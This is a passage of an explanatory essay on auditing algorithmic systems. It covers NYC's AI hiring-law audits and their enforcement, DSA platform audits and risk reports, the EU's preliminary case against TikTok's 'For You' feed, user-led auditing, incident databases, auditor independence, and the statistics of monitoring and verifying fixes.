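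In an earlier collection that Gerchick and colleagues describe, 96% of 386 published impact ratios were above 0.8, the level that the four-fifths rule requires. But many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the audits leave those applicants out. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also rejects 20 people who didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8 in this way.

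For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% learns little from this, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very unequal shares in the top 5%. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology contractor's summary.

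The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city to complain about a hiring tool, only three reached the right place. Better call handling would help, but applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain, and the notice that would tell them comes from the employer. An employer that hides its tool therefore prevents the complaints that might expose it. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI.

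The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. These changes should give it more of the expertise that Kearns and Roth found lacking. So far, though, students and civil-liberties researchers have revealed more about compliance with the law than the department has.

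### Yearly audits under the DSA

Under the DSA, very large platforms must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, January 2026) compares four of the first audit reports, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers looked at how the auditors had checked three rules:

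| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the feed chooses posts | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No profiled ads for minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows identified minors no ads | Left age checks unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
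| No ads targeted using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers can't select such data | Noted that contracts make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

These checks measure different things. A setting can be easy to find but have no effect on the feed. A keyword filter can block an ad that mentions depression, but it can't show whether the platform delivers other ads to people it has inferred are depressed. The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing, which relies on inspecting documents, interviewing managers and checking that a control works at the time of the audit. These methods are better suited to financial records than to a feed that changes daily.

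The conclusions also seemed to depend on how frank the auditors were. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones on evidence that was no stronger. The audit reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, although the platforms differ. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, so the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But readers can't tell from the public reports which platform complies best.

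The platform's own explanations can also badly mislead an auditor who relies on them. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts that had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues recommend adding test accounts to the yearly audits, with minors and adults matched much as in Solarova's study of advertising on TikTok. If the minors didn't get significantly fewer ads matching their interests than the adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling them. But with only a few accounts, the difference can fail to reach significance even if the platform obeys the ban, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that it was profiling minors. A better test would be whether minors with an interest in beauty, for example, get more beauty ads than minors without one.

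### The 2026 risk reports

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews this year's risk assessments and audits, which platforms were still publishing at the time. Most companies now compare their protection of children with the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them. Snapchat added risks to its list, including criminals recruiting children.

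The reports also treat generative AI as part of many risks, whereas a year earlier most companies had called it an emerging threat. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. Nobody outside TikTok knows how many AI-generated videos it failed to label, so outsiders can't calculate what share it labelled.

A company that assesses its own risks can avoid discussing its own part in them. X acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discusses images that people make elsewhere and bring to the platform. X's own chatbot, Grok, had posted millions of sexualised images there at the start of the year, and the Commission is investigating.

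Pornhub's audit shows that an auditor paid by the platform can still rule against it. Pornhub refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that visitors would move to less safe sites and that the checks could threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit detected the problem but didn't solve it, because an auditor can only report a problem, leaving a regulator to act on the report.

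### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA over "rabbit holes" (the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The more a user watches or likes a kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. The Commission says that this can damage mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, and that TikTok neither assessed the risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

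The finding is not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and contest it, and faces a fine of up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover if the Commission confirms the breach. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", said they "distort our platform's architecture and our commitment to user safety", and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok had also called an earlier preliminary finding, from February, "categorically false". That finding concerned features such as endless scrolling and autoplay (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

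The investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. Each video is harmless enough on its own, so an audit that judged videos one at a time would have found nothing. Officials said they obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. Without needing the algorithm itself, they concluded that TikTok's system for varying the feed was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

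Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company accepts that repeated viewing of similar videos may harm people even when each video follows the rules. TikTok's main safeguard is software meant to avoid recommending such videos one after another. But when TikTok rated the remaining risk as "medium", it relied partly on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. As Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't show whether a user is still getting a fifth permitted video in a row about sadness. The measure therefore lacked construct validity for the risk TikTok was rating.

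The Commission's case is the best evidence so far that a regulator can do roughly what Kearns and Roth had in mind. It was also slow and expensive. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their tools. They sensibly keep the test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this means outside researchers can't yet repeat the tests. The Commission's public account also doesn't say how many users fall into rabbit holes, or for how long, so it is better evidence that the design is harmful than of how common the harm is.

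In September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a law that would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to choose what children see. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the proposal.

### What users notice

Users see far more of a system than any auditor can. In 2021, Hong Shen and colleagues coined the term *everyday auditing* for when users notice a fault in ordinary use, tell others, and test it together.

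In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. People tested this by posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, then swapping the positions to see which face the preview showed. Twitter had found no bias when it tested the software before release. When it tested again, it found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people, and in 2021 it largely stopped using the software.

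The users were right that the bias existed, but they couldn't have measured it, because the examples that spread were the most striking ones and people whose tests showed no bias had little reason to post them. The formal test measured the bias after users had shown the company where to look. It is probably best for users to point out possible biases and for auditors to measure them.

User reporting works only when users can see the fault, as anyone could by comparing a Twitter preview with the original photograph. A rejected job applicant usually can't see whether the algorithm was at fault.

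### Why a count of incidents isn't a rate

Incident databases are meant to keep reports like these from being forgotten. The AI Incident Database, started in 2020, takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles. Its editors check them and group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that uses software to search the world's news for such events and group the articles.

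Both are useful for finding out what can go wrong. An auditor of a benefits system can look up how others have failed and test for the same faults. But the number of incidents in a database can't show how common violations are, or even whether they are becoming more common. Suppose that 10,000 violations happen every year and newspapers report 1% of them. If journalists become more interested in AI and report 2%, the count will double from 100 to 200 even though there are no more violations than before. The count also doesn't account for how much AI is used. If use grows tenfold and incidents only double, the risk per use has fallen by four-fifths, as long as the share that gets reported stays the same.

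Incidents also differ enormously in size, but a database that counts events would record Robodebt, which affected 433,000 people, as one incident and a chatbot's single embarrassing reply as another. News reports favour rich countries, famous companies and harms that make a good story, so a freelancer who slowly drops down a platform's search results is unlikely to appear in them.

An operator knows how many people use its system, so it can turn their reports into something closer to a rate. It could publish the number of reports per million users each month and check a random sample of the reports. It would also need an occasional survey to estimate what share of people who encounter a violation report it. Without the survey, a drop in reports could look like an improvement in safety when the reporting button had only become harder to find.

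### Who picks and pays the auditor

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls an auditor internal if it has a contract with the company it audits and external if it doesn't. By this definition, the "independent" auditors under the DSA are internal. They get access to staff and documents, but the platform chooses and pays them, so an auditor that is too strict may lose a client. External auditors, such as academics and journalists, don't have this problem, but they struggle to get information, and companies can retaliate against them. Birhane and colleagues also found that only some audits lead to any change.

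Having platforms pay their auditors directly creates a needless conflict of interest, even though Pornhub's failed audits show that payment doesn't always buy a good result. A regulator could instead collect a fee from the operators and assign the auditors itself, changing them every few years. The Meta settlement goes partway by requiring both the states and the company to approve the auditor. The main risk of public control is that a government could choose auditors who will pressure a platform over political speech. Whoever assigns the auditors should therefore be independent of ministers, and the methods and results should be as public as possible without making the audits easy to game.

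### How often to test and when to act

The right interval between tests depends on how quickly the system changes and how long a fault can be allowed to last. Suppose a faulty update stays in place for three months. A test on one random day a year has a 25% chance of falling in that period. Four evenly spaced tests a year would catch it, if each test can detect the fault. Operators should also have to repeat the test after any major change to the model.

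An auditor who monitors an algorithm continuously has to set an alarm level that balances false alarms against missed faults. Suppose a regulator checks a random sample of 10,000 views every week, and the normal rate of violations is 0.1%. It will find 10 violations a week on average, but the number will vary by chance.

| Alarm level | False alarms if the rate stays at 0.1% | Chance of an alarm each week if the rate doubles |
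|---|---|---|
| 15 or more violations | About once every 12 weeks | 90% |
| 20 or more violations | About once every 5½ years | 53% |

A regulator can use the lower level to trigger a simple response, such as checking a second sample, and the higher level to trigger a more demanding one, such as a formal investigation. The higher level would still usually detect a doubling within two weeks. Both levels detect only changes in the rate, so if 0.1% is already too high, the regulator also needs a limit on the rate itself. New York's law does not set even that limit.

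### Checking that a fix worked

To check a fix, the auditor first repeats the test that found the fault, using the same definition and method. But the number of violations can fall even if the operator has done nothing. If there are usually about 10 violations a week and a chance week of 20 raises the alarm, the next week will probably have about 10, as if the operator had halved the rate. To avoid this mistake, the auditor can take a fresh sample after the alarm but before the fix, and use it as the baseline.

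Violations may also fall for a reason unrelated to the fix, such as a school holiday. The best way to rule this out is to delay the fix for a comparison group, but that raises an ethical problem. According to an internal TikTok review that Martin describes, the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users. One of those users was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can tell from this whether the changes would have saved him.

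A tenth of TikTok's users is also far more people than such a test needs. If 10% of users normally get long runs of harmful videos, about 13,500 people in each group are enough to detect a fall to 9%. An operator can therefore keep the comparison group small, end the test as soon as the result is clear, and leave out children and anyone who has already shown signs of distress. If withholding the fix would still be too dangerous, the operator can introduce it for everyone at once. The auditor can then compare the trend with that on a similar platform that made no change, although the result will be less certain.
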